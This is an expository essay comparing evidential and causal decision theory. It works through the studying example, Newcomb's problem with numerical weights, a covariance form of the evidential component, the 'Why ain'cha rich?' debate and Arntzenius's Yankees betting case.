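# Evidential decision theory: why it counts what a choice indicates, and the main objections

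## Choosing by conditional expectation

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), a rational agent facing uncertainty should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on choosing it. Everything the choice is evidence for therefore counts towards the act's value, whether or not the act causes it. In *Evidential Decision Theory*, a short defence of the theory, Arif Ahmed (2021) advises people to think about what their decisions reveal instead of what they cause, and summarises the rule as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do."

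The main rival to evidential decision theory is causal decision theory (CDT), the rule of choosing the act with the best expected effects. The two rules lead to the same choice in most everyday decisions, because an act is usually evidence for what it causes. They can lead to different choices when an act is a sign of something good that it does not help cause, and philosophers have argued over those cases for more than fifty years.

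### Acts, states and credences

Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of acts, states, outcomes, utilities and credences. An act is something the agent can do. A state is a way the world might be, for all the agent knows, that affects how the act turns out. The states must form a partition, which means that exactly one of them must hold. An act and a state together determine an outcome. The agent's utility for an outcome is a number that measures how much the agent wants it. Utility need not match market price. Ahmed remarks that diamonds cost more than water, but a thirsty person would not care. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1.

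The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Ahmed's first example is a bet on one of two racehorses. The bettor is 75% confident that Red Cadeaux will win and 25% confident that Dunaden will. A winning bet on Red Cadeaux has utility 8, a winning bet on Dunaden has utility 10, and a losing bet has utility 0. Betting on Red Cadeaux has an expected utility of 0.75 × 8 = 6, and betting on Dunaden has an expected utility of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so the bettor should back Red Cadeaux.

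That sum is easy because placing a bet neither influences the race nor gives the bettor any evidence about who will win it. The same two credences serve for both acts. Many decisions are less tidy, and Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* shows the trouble with a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. She takes "will pass" and "won't pass" as her states:

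| | Will pass | Won't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Pass, no fun: utility 1 | Fail, no fun: utility −8 |
| Don't study | Pass, fun: utility 5 | Fail, fun: utility −2 |

In each column the lower row is better, so whether she is going to pass or fail, she may as well have fun. An act that is better than another in every state dominates it, and the student concludes that she should not study.

If the student uses a single credence p for passing, not studying still has the higher expected utility, since 7p − 2 is greater than studying's 9p − 8 for any p from 0 to 1. The mistake is using the same p for both options, when she is far more likely to pass if she studies. Schwarz supposes that she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so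 she should study.

### Jeffrey's rule and news value

The repair generalises. The probability of a state S conditional on an act A, written P(S | A), is the probability that both hold divided by the probability of the act:

P(S | A) = P(S & A) / P(A)

The ratio is defined only when P(A) is above zero, so the agent must not have ruled the act out. Suppose the student's credence that she will study is 0.5, and her credence that she will both study and pass is 0.45. Dividing 0.45 by 0.5 gives the 0.9 in the example.

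The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey made conditional probabilities the weights in expected utility. Writing u for the utility of an outcome and V for the value of an act, his rule is:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A & S), summed over all the states S

Under EDT, an agent should choose an act with the highest V. The states only have to be detailed enough that each one, together with the act, determines everything the agent cares about. They can depend on the act in any way, because the conditional weights already account for the dependence.

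V is called news value, and the name is fairly literal. Suppose a perfectly reliable informant tells the student only that she is going to study. She would revise her credence in passing to 0.9, and her prospects, by her own lights, would then be worth 0.1. Before the message they were worth the average over what she might do, which is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.25. The message is good news because it raises that value, and the opposite message would be bad news. Jeffrey's rule evaluates an act like any other proposition, such as one about a change in the weather, by how welcome it would be to learn that it is true.

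One can also drop the states and weight the utility of each outcome by its probability conditional on the act. Schwarz gives a case where this helps. An agent can take £10 for certain or a coin flip that pays £20 on heads and nothing on tails, and nobody will flip the coin if the agent takes the £10. "The coin lands heads" and "the coin lands tails" are not a partition here, since the coin may never be flipped. Weighting the outcomes directly shows that each option is worth £10, provided that utility is linear in money.

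### Evidence and causes

In the student's case, the act is evidence of passing because it helps to cause passing. But one event can be evidence of another without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. A toss that lands heads is evidence that the next toss will too, though the first has no influence on the second. Conditional probability reflects both kinds of evidence, and so does V.

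Defenders of CDT want a measure that responds only to influence. To build one, they separate what the act can affect from what it cannot. A background state, K, is a full specification of the facts relevant to the outcome that the act does not cause, including facts about what would lead to what. With background states as the partition, the two theories look like this:

EDT: V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × V(A & K)

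CDT: U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A & K)

The last term in both lines is the value of doing A when the background is K, averaged over whatever K leaves open. The theories differ only in the weight they give each K. CDT holds the credences in background states fixed while comparing acts, because the act cannot change those states. EDT uses the agent's credences conditional on the act, which shifts weight towards the background states in which the act is more likely.

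CDT can handle the student's case because she can affect whether she passes, so passing is not a background state. Suppose she has credence 0.2 that she would pass whatever she did, 0.7 that she would pass only by studying, and 0.1 that she would fail whatever she did. These are the background states, facts about her and the exam that her choice does not cause. CDT gives studying 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6. EDT gives the same totals because her choice is no evidence about which background state she is in. If studying were also a sign of talent, for example, P(K | A) and P(K) would differ, and the CDT and EDT totals could differ too.

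### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case in which the totals differ is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960. In Schwarz's version, an agent faces a transparent box holding £1,000 and an opaque box holding either £1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Last night a demon scanned the agent's brain and predicted the choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she predicted one-boxing and left it empty otherwise. She has made the same offer to many people and has almost always predicted correctly. The agent knows all this and wants only as much money as possible.

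| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | £1,000,000 | £0 |
| Take both boxes | £1,001,000 | £1,000 |

What the demon did last night is a background state because the agent cannot change it now, but the agent's choice is strong evidence about it. Suppose that, conditional on either act, the agent is 95% confident that the prediction is right, and that utility is measured in money. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000 and two-boxing is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000, so an agent who follows EDT takes one box.

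The demon's accuracy does not affect the choice under CDT. Let p be the agent's credence that the million is there. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, with the same p in both because the choice does not affect whether the million is there. Two-boxing is worth 1,000 more at any value of p, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes.

The CDT calculation has the same form as the student's reasoning. It uses a single credence for both rows, and one act dominates. The student was wrong to reason that way because her studying affected whether she would pass. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent in Newcomb's problem would also be wrong. The answer seems obvious to most people, but the online essay *Newcomb's Problem* quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick's remark that they "divide almost evenly" over what it is.

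### Where the two theories came from

Jeffrey set out his theory in *The Logic of Decision* in 1965. Until then, the standard theory was the statistician Leonard Savage's. In his textbook chapter *Decision Theory*, Michael Titelbaum says Jeffrey improved on Savage by also covering states whose probabilities depend on the act. Nozick published Newcomb's puzzle in 1969. According to the *Preface to this edition* (2016) of the philosopher Ellery Eells's *Rational Decision and Causality*, Nozick presented it as a conflict between Jeffrey's expected utility and the principle of dominance.

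The causal alternative took shape over the next decade. Robert Stalnaker suggested in a letter of 1972 that the weights should be probabilities of conditionals about what would happen if the agent acted. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed this suggestion in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). They distinguished two quantities still known as V, which measures how good an act is as news, and U, which measures how well it serves the agent's goals. Brian Skyrms and David Lewis then replaced the conditionals with partitions of background states, as in the formula above. In *Causal decision theory* (1981, reprinted 1988), Lewis also made the most quoted complaint against EDT, that it commends "an irrational policy of managing the news", which means choosing an act because it would be a good sign, even though it does nothing to bring about the good thing it signals.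 The several versions of CDT are equivalent under some auxiliary assumptions, so the choice among them matters little here.

Jeffrey's theory came to be called "evidential" only to distinguish it from the newer causal decision theories (CDT), and Jeffrey did not defend it against them. According to the *Preface to this edition*, he thought CDT gave the right answer in Newcomb's problem. Ahmed gave the fullest defence much later, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) and then in a short book published in 2021.

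### Doing without causes

An agent needs only credences and utilities to apply Jeffrey's rule. If the student learns that nine in ten people like her pass the exam when they study, and two in ten pass when they don't, she can work out V without any view on how studying leads to passing. Even Lewis granted that the noncausal theory is "simple, elegant, powerful, and conceptually economical", though he added that it is not quite right.

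The simplicity of evidential decision theory (EDT) matters to people who find causation obscure. A conditional probability is a ratio of two credences, whereas philosophers don't agree on what causation is, and Bertrand Russell wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy altogether. Jeffrey's motive was parsimony, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Ahmed goes further and calls causality "a pointless superstition" in the first sentence of *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). In a review of the book, Paul Weirich (2015) lists among Ahmed's claims for EDT that it is simpler because it needs no information about causal relations.

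In *Reading Evidence, Decision and Causality*, a blog post on the opening chapters of Ahmed's book, Schwarz shares Ahmed's distrust of causation as a basic ingredient of the world but denies that CDT depends on it. He prefers to state CDT in terms of what would be the case if the agent were to choose A. To a first approximation, this means considering worlds that match the actual one in everything causally independent of the choice. Schwarz admits that this uses a causal notion, but only in a rough gloss that a better analysis might replace. Ahmed also objects that CDT is harder to apply than EDT because its background states have to be extremely detailed. Schwarz thinks neither theory is easier. He argues that EDT looks easy because Ahmed starts from preferences that already rank propositions by news value, and that CDT would look easy to a theorist who started from preferences about how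 good it would be if a proposition were true.

The same point weakens another argument for EDT, from Schwarz's textbook. Jeffrey's rule measures how desirable any proposition is, including propositions about acts, so EDT amounts to choosing the most desirable act available. A defender of CDT must hold that a rational agent sometimes chooses a less desirable act over a more desirable one, which sounds odd. But "desirable" here means desirable to learn, and the defender can reply that an agent may want to do something they would be sorry to hear about.

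EDT still has the advantage of using fewer concepts. Schwarz, who rejects the theory, concedes this and counts it in EDT's favour. The advantage is modest, since a simpler rule is of little use if it leads to bad choices. Ahmed's own case in the 2014 book rests mostly on particular decisions in which the two theories appear to disagree.

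## How a choice changes the weight of possible worlds

Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights each background state K by P(K | A), whereas causal decision theory (CDT) weights it by P(K). Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, connects the two:

P(K | A) = P(K) × P(A | K) / P(A)

The new weight of a background state K is its old weight multiplied by P(A | K) / P(A). P(A | K) is how likely the agent is to choose A if K holds. P(A) is the average of those likelihoods over all the background states, weighted by each state's probability. A background state therefore gains weight if the act is more likely there than on average, and loses weight if it is less likely. The ratio does not depend on the number of copies of the agent in a world.

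The student deciding whether to study shows how this works. Her credences in the three background states are the same as before, but suppose now that studying is also a sign of talent, so that she is likelier to study in some of the states than in others:

| Background state | Credence | Probability of studying in that state | Ratio to the average (0.5) | Credence given studying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
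| Would pass either way | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.28 |
| Would pass only by studying | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Would fail either way | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

With the weights in the last column, studying has an EDT value of 0.28 × 1 + 0.70 × 1 + 0.02 × (−8) = 0.82. Its CDT value is still 0.1. By the same calculation, the EDT value of not studying falls from −0.6 to −1.16. Both theories still recommend studying, but EDT now does so by a wider margin, because studying would be a sign that she is not bound to fail.

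### Two kinds of information in one act

An agent that conditions on an act can learn both what the act would cause and what the world was already like. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the example of looking at cat pictures online, which is a way to procrastinate and may also be evidence that the air in the room is bad.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow separates the two kinds of information in the formula itself. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, divides each state into K, the facts that are not causally downstream of the act, and C, the facts that are:

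V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × Σ P(C | K & A) × V(K & C & A)

The outer sum runs over K and the inner sum over C. The term P(C | K & A) gives the causal information, such as how likely the student is to pass if she studies and has a given level of talent. The term P(K | A) gives the evidential information, such as how talented she probably is, given that she studies. CDT keeps the inner sum and replaces P(K | A) with P(K).

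K can include facts about the future as well as the past. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, use the same division and call the facts in K "upstream", but they mean only that these facts are not downstream. For example, an event on a distant planet tomorrow belongs in K if nothing the agent does will affect it.

### The evidential component as a covariance

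The evidential component of an act is what remains of its EDT value after subtracting its CDT value. Since the two formulas share the term V(A & K), the subtraction leaves only the difference in weights:

V(A) − U(A) = Σ [P(K | A) − P(K)] × V(A & K)

Replacing P(K | A) by the right-hand side of Bayes' theorem, and moving the division by P(A) to the front, gives:

V(A) − U(A) = (1 / P(A)) × Σ P(K) × [P(A | K) − P(A)] × V(A & K)

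The sum in this line is a covariance, a measure of whether two quantities tend to be high together. To calculate a covariance, one takes each quantity's deviation from its own average, multiplies the two deviations, and averages the products. The quantities here are P(A | K), how likely the act is in each background state, and V(A & K), how well it would go there. The average of P(A | K) is P(A), so the square bracket is already a deviation. One could subtract the average of V(A & K) as well, but the total would stay the same because the deviations in the bracket average to zero. The result is:

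V(A) = U(A) + Cov(P(A | K), V(A & K)) / P(A)

The evidential component is positive when the agent is more likely to do the act in background states where it would go well, and negative when the agent is more likely to do it in states where it would go badly. If the act is equally likely in every background state, it is no evidence about the background, so the covariance is zero and the EDT and CDT values are equal. The component is also zero if the act would go equally well in every background state, because evidence about the background then makes no difference to the act's value. Because the covariance is divided by P(A), a given covariance produces a larger component when the agent thought the act unlikely.

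*Lost in the Funnel* (2026) proves the same identity for systems that score candidates and let only some through. Among candidates with similar scores, the average amount by which the selected ones exceed their scores equals the average excess for the whole group plus a second term, which is the covariance between excess and selection divided by the fraction selected. If an interviewer notices abilities that the score misses, the people she selects will do better than their scores predict, although she has done nothing to improve them. Conditioning on an act likewise selects the worlds in which the agent does it, and those worlds may be better or worse than average for reasons unrelated to the act's effects.

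Statisticians call it confounding when a common cause makes an act and an outcome go together, and they usually want to remove its influence. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) writes the EDT value of an act as the average utility among people who in fact do it, and the CDT value as the average utility if an outside intervention made everyone do it. If a genetic lesion causes both smoking and cancer, smokers will have worse outcomes than non-smokers even if smoking is harmless. A researcher who wants to know what smoking does must discount the part of that difference due to the lesion. It does not follow that someone deciding whether to smoke must discount it too, because the researcher is asking only about effects, and EDT and CDT disagree about whether effects are all that should matter to a choice.

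### Newcomb's problem in numbers

Newcomb's problem makes the evidential component very large. Suppose that, before deciding, the agent is equally confident that they will take one box and that they will take two. Suppose also that they are 95% confident that the prediction is right, conditional on either act. Their credence that the million is there is then 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5. One can picture the agent's uncertainty as 200 equally likely worlds:

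| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 95 worlds | 5 worlds |
| Two-boxing | 5 worlds | 95 worlds |

One-boxing has a probability of 0.95 if the box contains the million, 0.05 if the box is empty, and 0.5 on average. Conditioning on one-boxing therefore multiplies the weight of the full box by 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 and the weight of the empty box by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. The weights go from 0.5 each to 0.95 for the full box and 0.05 for the empty one. Conditioning on two-boxing instead gives the full box a weight of 0.05 and the empty box 0.95.

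The covariance formula expresses this shift in money. For one-boxing, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.45 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × (−0.45) × 0 = 225,000, and dividing by the 0.5 probability of one-boxing gives an evidential component of 450,000. For two-boxing, the component is −450,000. Adding these components to the CDT values of 500,000 for one-boxing and 501,000 for two-boxing gives the familiar EDT values of 950,000 and 51,000.

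Now suppose that the agent starts out 90% confident of one-boxing, with the predictor as accurate as before. Their credence that the million is there rises to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, which changes the CDT values and the components but leaves the EDT values as they were:

| | CDT value | Evidential component | EDT value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing, 50% prior | 500,000 | +450,000 | 950,000 |
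| Two-boxing, 50% prior | 501,000 | −450,000 | 51,000 |
| One-boxing, 90% prior | 860,000 | +90,000 | 950,000 |
| Two-boxing, 90% prior | 861,000 | −810,000 | 51,000 |

An agent who is already fairly sure of one-boxing expects the million, so one-boxing adds little news, while two-boxing would be an unpleasant surprise. With either prior, one-boxing makes the million 90 percentage points more probable than two-boxing does, so the expected payoff from the million is 900,000 higher. The extra 1,000 in the transparent box is small by comparison.

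The EDT values are independent of the million's prior probability only because "95% accurate" here means 95% conditional on each act, which is also how Gallow defines a predictor's reliability. Accuracy could instead be defined conditional on what is in the box, so that 95% of people with a full box take one box and 95% of people with an empty box take two. The EDT values would then depend on the prior probability. If it were 0.9, one-boxing would be worth about 994,000 and two-boxing about 322,000. EDT would still favour one-boxing, but knowing only that a predictor is "95% accurate" is not enough to calculate the values.

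EDT can still recommend one-boxing when the predictor is much less accurate. In Gallow's version of the problem, a game show offers a possible $1,000,000 behind one door and a certain $10,000 behind another, and the producers' prediction is only 51% reliable. Opening the first door alone has an EDT value of $510,000, and opening both has a value of $500,000. Opening only the first door makes the million just 2 percentage points more likely than opening both, but that difference is worth $20,000, twice the certain prize. With £1,000 in the transparent box, as in the earlier version, EDT recommends one-boxing at any accuracy above 50.05%.

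Everitt and colleagues conclude that problems with this structure are fairly common. People predict whether their spouses will be faithful and whether their employees will be trustworthy, and they often do better than chance. If enough depends on such a prediction, the evidential component can outweigh the act's ordinary effects. But predictability is not quite sufficient, because the act must still be evidence about the prediction after the agent has accounted for everything they know about themselves. A spouse or an employee may have a good deal of such self-knowledge.

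### What the reweighting does not imply

The calculation doesn't require the choice to affect the past. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, the philosopher Boris Kment describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent is certain that there is no backwards causation and is 99% confident that an oracle has predicted correctly. Kment calculates that EDT still gives one-boxing a value of 990,000 and two-boxing a value of 11,000.

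With the even prior, the agent's credence in the million is 0.5 for as long as they remain undecided. The figures 0.95 and 0.05 do not conflict, because they are conditional credences, which describe what the agent would believe on learning that they had one-boxed or two-boxed. Weighted by the probability of each act, they average 0.5. The agent therefore cannot expect their choice to bring good news about the box on average. One-boxing is good news only compared with what the agent expected before choosing.

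*Decisions are not about changing the world*, a post on an online forum, takes the more radical view that making a decision means discovering which possible world is the actual one. It applies this to Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where the only possible worlds are one in which the agent takes one box and wins and one in which the agent takes two and loses. The post compares a person making a choice to a passenger turning a fake steering wheel. A commenter objects that real cars have real steering wheels, and that people, animals and some machines plainly do steer things.

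EDT does not depend on the outcome of that exchange. An agent can believe that their choices have all the usual effects and still notice that those choices are evidence about other things. Jeffrey's rule accounts for both without requiring any view about free will.

### Two senses of "indirect effect"

In the study of causation, an indirect effect is one that passes through something in between. People sometimes use the phrase differently, to describe what an act merely indicates. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis, or blood clots. Pregnancy also encourages thrombosis, and the pill prevents pregnancies, so the pill may raise the risk of thrombosis directly while lowering it indirectly.

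Pearl defines this kind of indirect effect by imagining a drug that gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin affects the disease. To isolate the effect that passes through the aspirin, one would withhold the drug but give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken on the drug. Any change in recovery would then be due to the aspirin alone. In ordinary treatment, the drug is still the ultimate cause, because it is the reason the patients take the aspirin.

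CDT and EDT both count effects like these in full. The effects are part of V(A & K), the value of the act in a given background state, and contribute nothing to the evidential component. The million in Newcomb's problem is different because the choice does not affect what is in the box. The prediction and the choice are correlated because the state of the agent's brain last night influenced both.

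The vocabulary makes it easy to confuse what a choice causes with what it indicates. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a set of answers to objections about cooperating with distant agents who reason in similar ways, uses the phrases "noncausal effects" of a person's actions and "acausal influence". These phrases are convenient, but "effect" and "influence" suggest that the act causes something. The term "evidential component" avoids that suggestion.

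A randomised experiment would separate the two senses. If a coin toss decides whether each person takes the pill, the pill still prevents pregnancies, so its indirect effect on thrombosis remains. If a coin toss decides whether the agent takes one box or two, and the demon cannot predict the coin, then each act is equally likely whether or not the million is there. The covariance is therefore zero, and the evidential component disappears.

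### The argument over the weights

Isaacs and Levinstein reject EDT, but they set out a short argument for its weights. An agent who wants to know how much utility an act A would bring should consider only the worlds in which they do it. The probability of K within those worlds is P(K | A), so K should get that weight.

A defender of CDT can accept the first step of this argument and still reject its conclusion. Kment points out that most decision theories, including CDT, treat an act's value as a weighted average over the worlds in which the agent does it. The theories differ in how they distribute the weight among those worlds.

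In the picture with 200 worlds, only the 100 worlds in the top row count in assessing one-boxing under either theory. Under EDT, those 100 worlds count equally, so the five with an empty box carry 5% of the weight. Under CDT, the empty box keeps its original credence of 0.5, so the same five worlds carry half the weight. Each then counts 19 times as much as a world in which a one-boxer finds the million. A follower of EDT can reasonably ask why the weights should differ when the agent thinks all of these worlds equally likely.

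The causalist answers that the five worlds also represent the 95 in which the agent takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. In any of those 95 worlds, taking only the opaque box would have left the agent with nothing, because that choice would not have put the million there. CDT holds fixed whatever the choice does not affect, including the contents of the box, so the weight of each background state remains P(K).

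Conditional probabilities describe what to expect given that the agent takes one box, while CDT's weights describe what taking one box would achieve in the agent's actual situation, whatever that is. The question of how well an act "would go" could mean either, so the short argument for EDT does not settle which should guide a choice.

According to Everitt and colleagues, defenders of causal decision theory commonly argue that an act under my direct control should not influence my beliefs about things it does not affect. They reply on behalf of EDT that if the act is more likely in some hidden states than in others, I should treat it as evidence about those states, whether or not there is a causal link. This reply follows from Bayes' theorem, so it succeeds against the argument as stated.

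But a defender of CDT can accept that the act is evidence. *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) distinguishes an agent's evidential probabilities, which describe what they believe, from their "effective" probabilities, which they use in choosing. Under EDT the two are the same. A follower of CDT accepts the same conditional probabilities as a follower of EDT but does not act on them in Newcomb's problem. On either theory, someone who has just taken both boxes should expect the opaque box to be empty. The follower of CDT does need a causal explanation of the correlation, and in Newcomb's problem the brain scan provides one.

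The objection then concerns choice rather than belief. Gallow adds a more exact diagnosis to Lewis's complaint about managing the news, and the 95% predictor can illustrate it. An agent almost certain of one-boxing would assign CDT values of about 950,000 to one-boxing and 951,000 to two-boxing, while an agent almost certain of two-boxing would assign about 50,000 and 51,000. For both agents, two-boxing is worth 1,000 more. EDT favours one-boxing because it compares the first agent's 950,000 for one-boxing with the second agent's 51,000 for two-boxing. To a causalist, most of that difference reflects how lucky each agent already is, and only the 1,000 depends on the choice.

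A defender of EDT would accept this description but deny that it reveals a mistake. Choosing an act gives the agent the evidence that comes with it, so it makes sense to judge each act by the credences they would have after choosing it. In *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz observes that each camp accuses the other of making the same kind of mistake as the student who decided not to study. Followers of EDT think the mistake is using the same credences for two acts when the states are not probabilistically independent of the acts, while followers of CDT think it is using states that the acts can influence.

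Isaacs and Levinstein think it is "far from clear" that EDT's policy, described this generally, is irrational. They also consider the verdict in Newcomb's problem a poor test, because philosophers still dispute it and because some other theories recommend one-boxing without giving any weight to good news as such. They think the case against EDT needs an example where EDT's advice is more plainly unreasonable and rival theories don't give the same advice.

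## Newcomb's problem and the argument from better results

People who take one box in Newcomb's problem usually leave with a million, and people who take both usually leave with a thousand. The best-known argument for evidential decision theory (EDT) is that this difference shows that one-boxing is the better choice. Philosophers call it the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, after a taunt that one-boxers liked to direct at two-boxers, as Lewis reported in 1981. It is the only argument for one-boxing that Ahmed discusses at any length in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*.

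### The premises

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, defend the argument, and Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out their version step by step. In slightly simplified form, it has three premises:

1. On average, one-boxers make more money than two-boxers.
2. Everyone who faces the problem can see that this is so.
3. If everyone can see that one option does better on average than another, it is rational to choose the option that does better.

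The conclusion is that the agent should take one box. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking two, so the argument, if sound, counts against CDT as a whole.

The first premise follows from the predictor's accuracy. At 95% accuracy, one-boxers receive an average of £950,000 and two-boxers £51,000. The second premise is equally secure, because the agent knows how reliable the predictor is. Defenders of CDT accept both premises and reject the third.

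The third premise sounds plausible. As Schwarz puts the case in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, practical rationality is about satisfying one's goals in light of one's beliefs. The agent's only goal here is money, and one-boxing is almost certain to bring in a million. But Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that if "does better on average" means having a higher expected return conditional on the choice, the premise restates EDT, and a defender of CDT has no reason to accept it.

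Wells thinks the argument is stronger as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers are richer than two-boxers, and a natural explanation is that they make better decisions. A defender of CDT then has to explain the gap another way.

### Unequal opportunities

Causalists usually explain the one-boxers' better results by saying that they had better opportunities. Schwarz notes in *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post on Ahmed's argument, that every one-boxer who left with $1,000,000 could have taken $1,001,000. The two-boxers who left with $1,000 would have got nothing by one-boxing. In both groups, two-boxing was worth $1,000 more, as the argument from dominance implies.

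Schwarz's textbook supports this explanation with an analogy. There are two buttons, labelled "dark" and "blonde". Blonde people get a million for pressing the button that matches their hair colour, and dark-haired people get a thousand. Almost everyone who presses "blonde" gets a million, and almost everyone who presses "dark" gets a thousand. A dark-haired person would still be making a mistake by pressing "blonde", because they never had a chance of the million.

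Wells gives a similar example with eye colour and extends it to the predictor. Suppose the prediction relies on a brain scan for some neural property that most one-boxers have and most two-boxers lack. Usually only people with the property get the chance of a million. One-boxers then end up richer because the predictor rewards that property, so their wealth isn't evidence that they chose well.

These analogies show that a group can end up richer without having chosen better, but they don't show that one-boxing is a mistake. People already know their own hair colour, so pressing a button gives them no further evidence about it. EDT therefore recommends the sensible option, as Wells acknowledges in the eye-colour case. Someone facing Newcomb's problem, by contrast, doesn't know whether they have the neural property, and their choice is strong evidence about it.

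Schwarz's textbook gives another argument for two-boxing, which doesn't compare groups. Suppose the agent has a friend who helped the demon prepare the boxes and who will signal which choice would be better. If the opaque box is empty, the friend will signal two-boxing, so that the agent gets at least £1,000. If it holds the million, the friend will also signal two-boxing, because £1,001,000 is more than £1,000,000. So the agent can follow the advice without looking at the signal, and should arguably do the same if the friend doesn't exist.

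Ignorance is often a good reason for not doing what an informed adviser would recommend. If miners are in one of two shafts and a flood is coming, an informed adviser would recommend blocking the shaft they are in, but a rescuer who doesn't know which shaft that is may do best to block neither. In Newcomb's problem, however, the agent knows what the informed advice would be, because it is the same whatever the opaque box contains.

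A follower of EDT has to deny that people should always act on advice of this kind. The case of the student deciding whether to study gives some support for denying it. A friend who somehow knew her result would advise her not to study, whether she was going to pass or fail, and she would be foolish to listen. The causalist can reply that her result, unlike the contents of the box, depends on what she chooses. But the argument from the friend then relies on the distinction between what a choice causes and what it only indicates, which a follower of EDT considers irrelevant.

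The appeal to opportunity may also commit causalists to a position in the debate about free will. In a Frankfurt case, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, someone makes a decision on their own, while a bystander stands ready to force the same decision if they show any sign of wavering. Advocates of these cases typically claim that the person had no opportunity to do otherwise. According to *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, causalists who accept that claim cannot also use lack of opportunity to excuse two-boxers for ending up poorer.

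### Which people to compare

Ahmed accepts that taking both boxes would bring in more money whatever the opaque box contains. He thinks this is beside the point, because people who pay attention to such facts consistently do worse than people who ignore them. Schwarz answers that the results are relevant only if the people being compared face the same choice. First-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but that is no reason to buy a first-class ticket. If a host serves an excellent dinner to supporters of CDT and rotten meat to supporters of EDT, the better meal is no evidence for CDT.

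Ahmed and Schwarz disagree about which people count as facing the same choice. Ahmed groups people by the information they have when they choose. Nobody in Newcomb's problem knows what is in the opaque box, so everyone belongs to one group, and one-boxers do better in it. Schwarz groups people by all the relevant facts outside their control, including the contents of the box. People with a full box form one group and people with an empty box another, and two-boxers do better by $1,000 in each. Schwarz admits that he can't justify his grouping without begging the question, and he thinks the same is true of Ahmed's.

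A version of the problem in which both boxes are transparent shows why Ahmed needs to restrict the comparison. EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes, because the agent can see what is in them. Functional decision theory, a more recent rival to both, recommends taking only one. A predictor who foresees these choices will usually leave the million for followers of functional decision theory and nothing for the others. If theories were judged only by their followers' average wealth, this case would count against EDT as well as CDT.

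Ahmed answers that people who see an empty box can't foresee getting a million from it, whatever they do. This is reasonable, but it weakens the original argument, which seemed to appeal to a plain fact about who ends up rich. The argument now depends on average returns among people with the same evidence, and EDT is already the rule of choosing the act with the highest such return. Schwarz concludes that the argument has EDT as a premise.

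Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* offers causalists a different way to connect rationality with money. In its dialogue, a two-boxer comes to hold that creating wealth over the long run is a sign of rationality, but merely having it is not. By that standard, two-boxing does better than one-boxing, because taking the second box always adds $1,000 to what the agent would otherwise have had.

### Cases in which EDT seems to do worse

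Several causalists have tried to use the same kind of argument against EDT. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting their decisions, and that EDT violates this requirement. The published version of 2008 includes a betting case that soon became a standard example. The Yankees and the Red Sox play a long series of games, and the Yankees win 90% of them. Before each game, the agent must choose one of two bets:

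| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

With no further information, betting on the Yankees is worth 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × (−$2) = $0.70, and betting on the Red Sox is worth −$0.70. But before the agent bets, a perfect predictor announces whether the bet will win or lose, without revealing which team will win.

If the predictor announces that the bettor will win, a bet on the Yankees would pay $1 and a bet on the Red Sox $2. If the predictor announces that the bettor will lose, the Yankees bet would lose $2 and the Red Sox bet $1. EDT therefore recommends the Red Sox after either announcement, but someone who always bets on the Red Sox loses an average of 70 cents a game. Arntzenius claims that CDT recommends the Yankees every time, since the announcement by itself is no evidence about which team will win. Followers of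 CDT would then gain an average of 70 cents a game.

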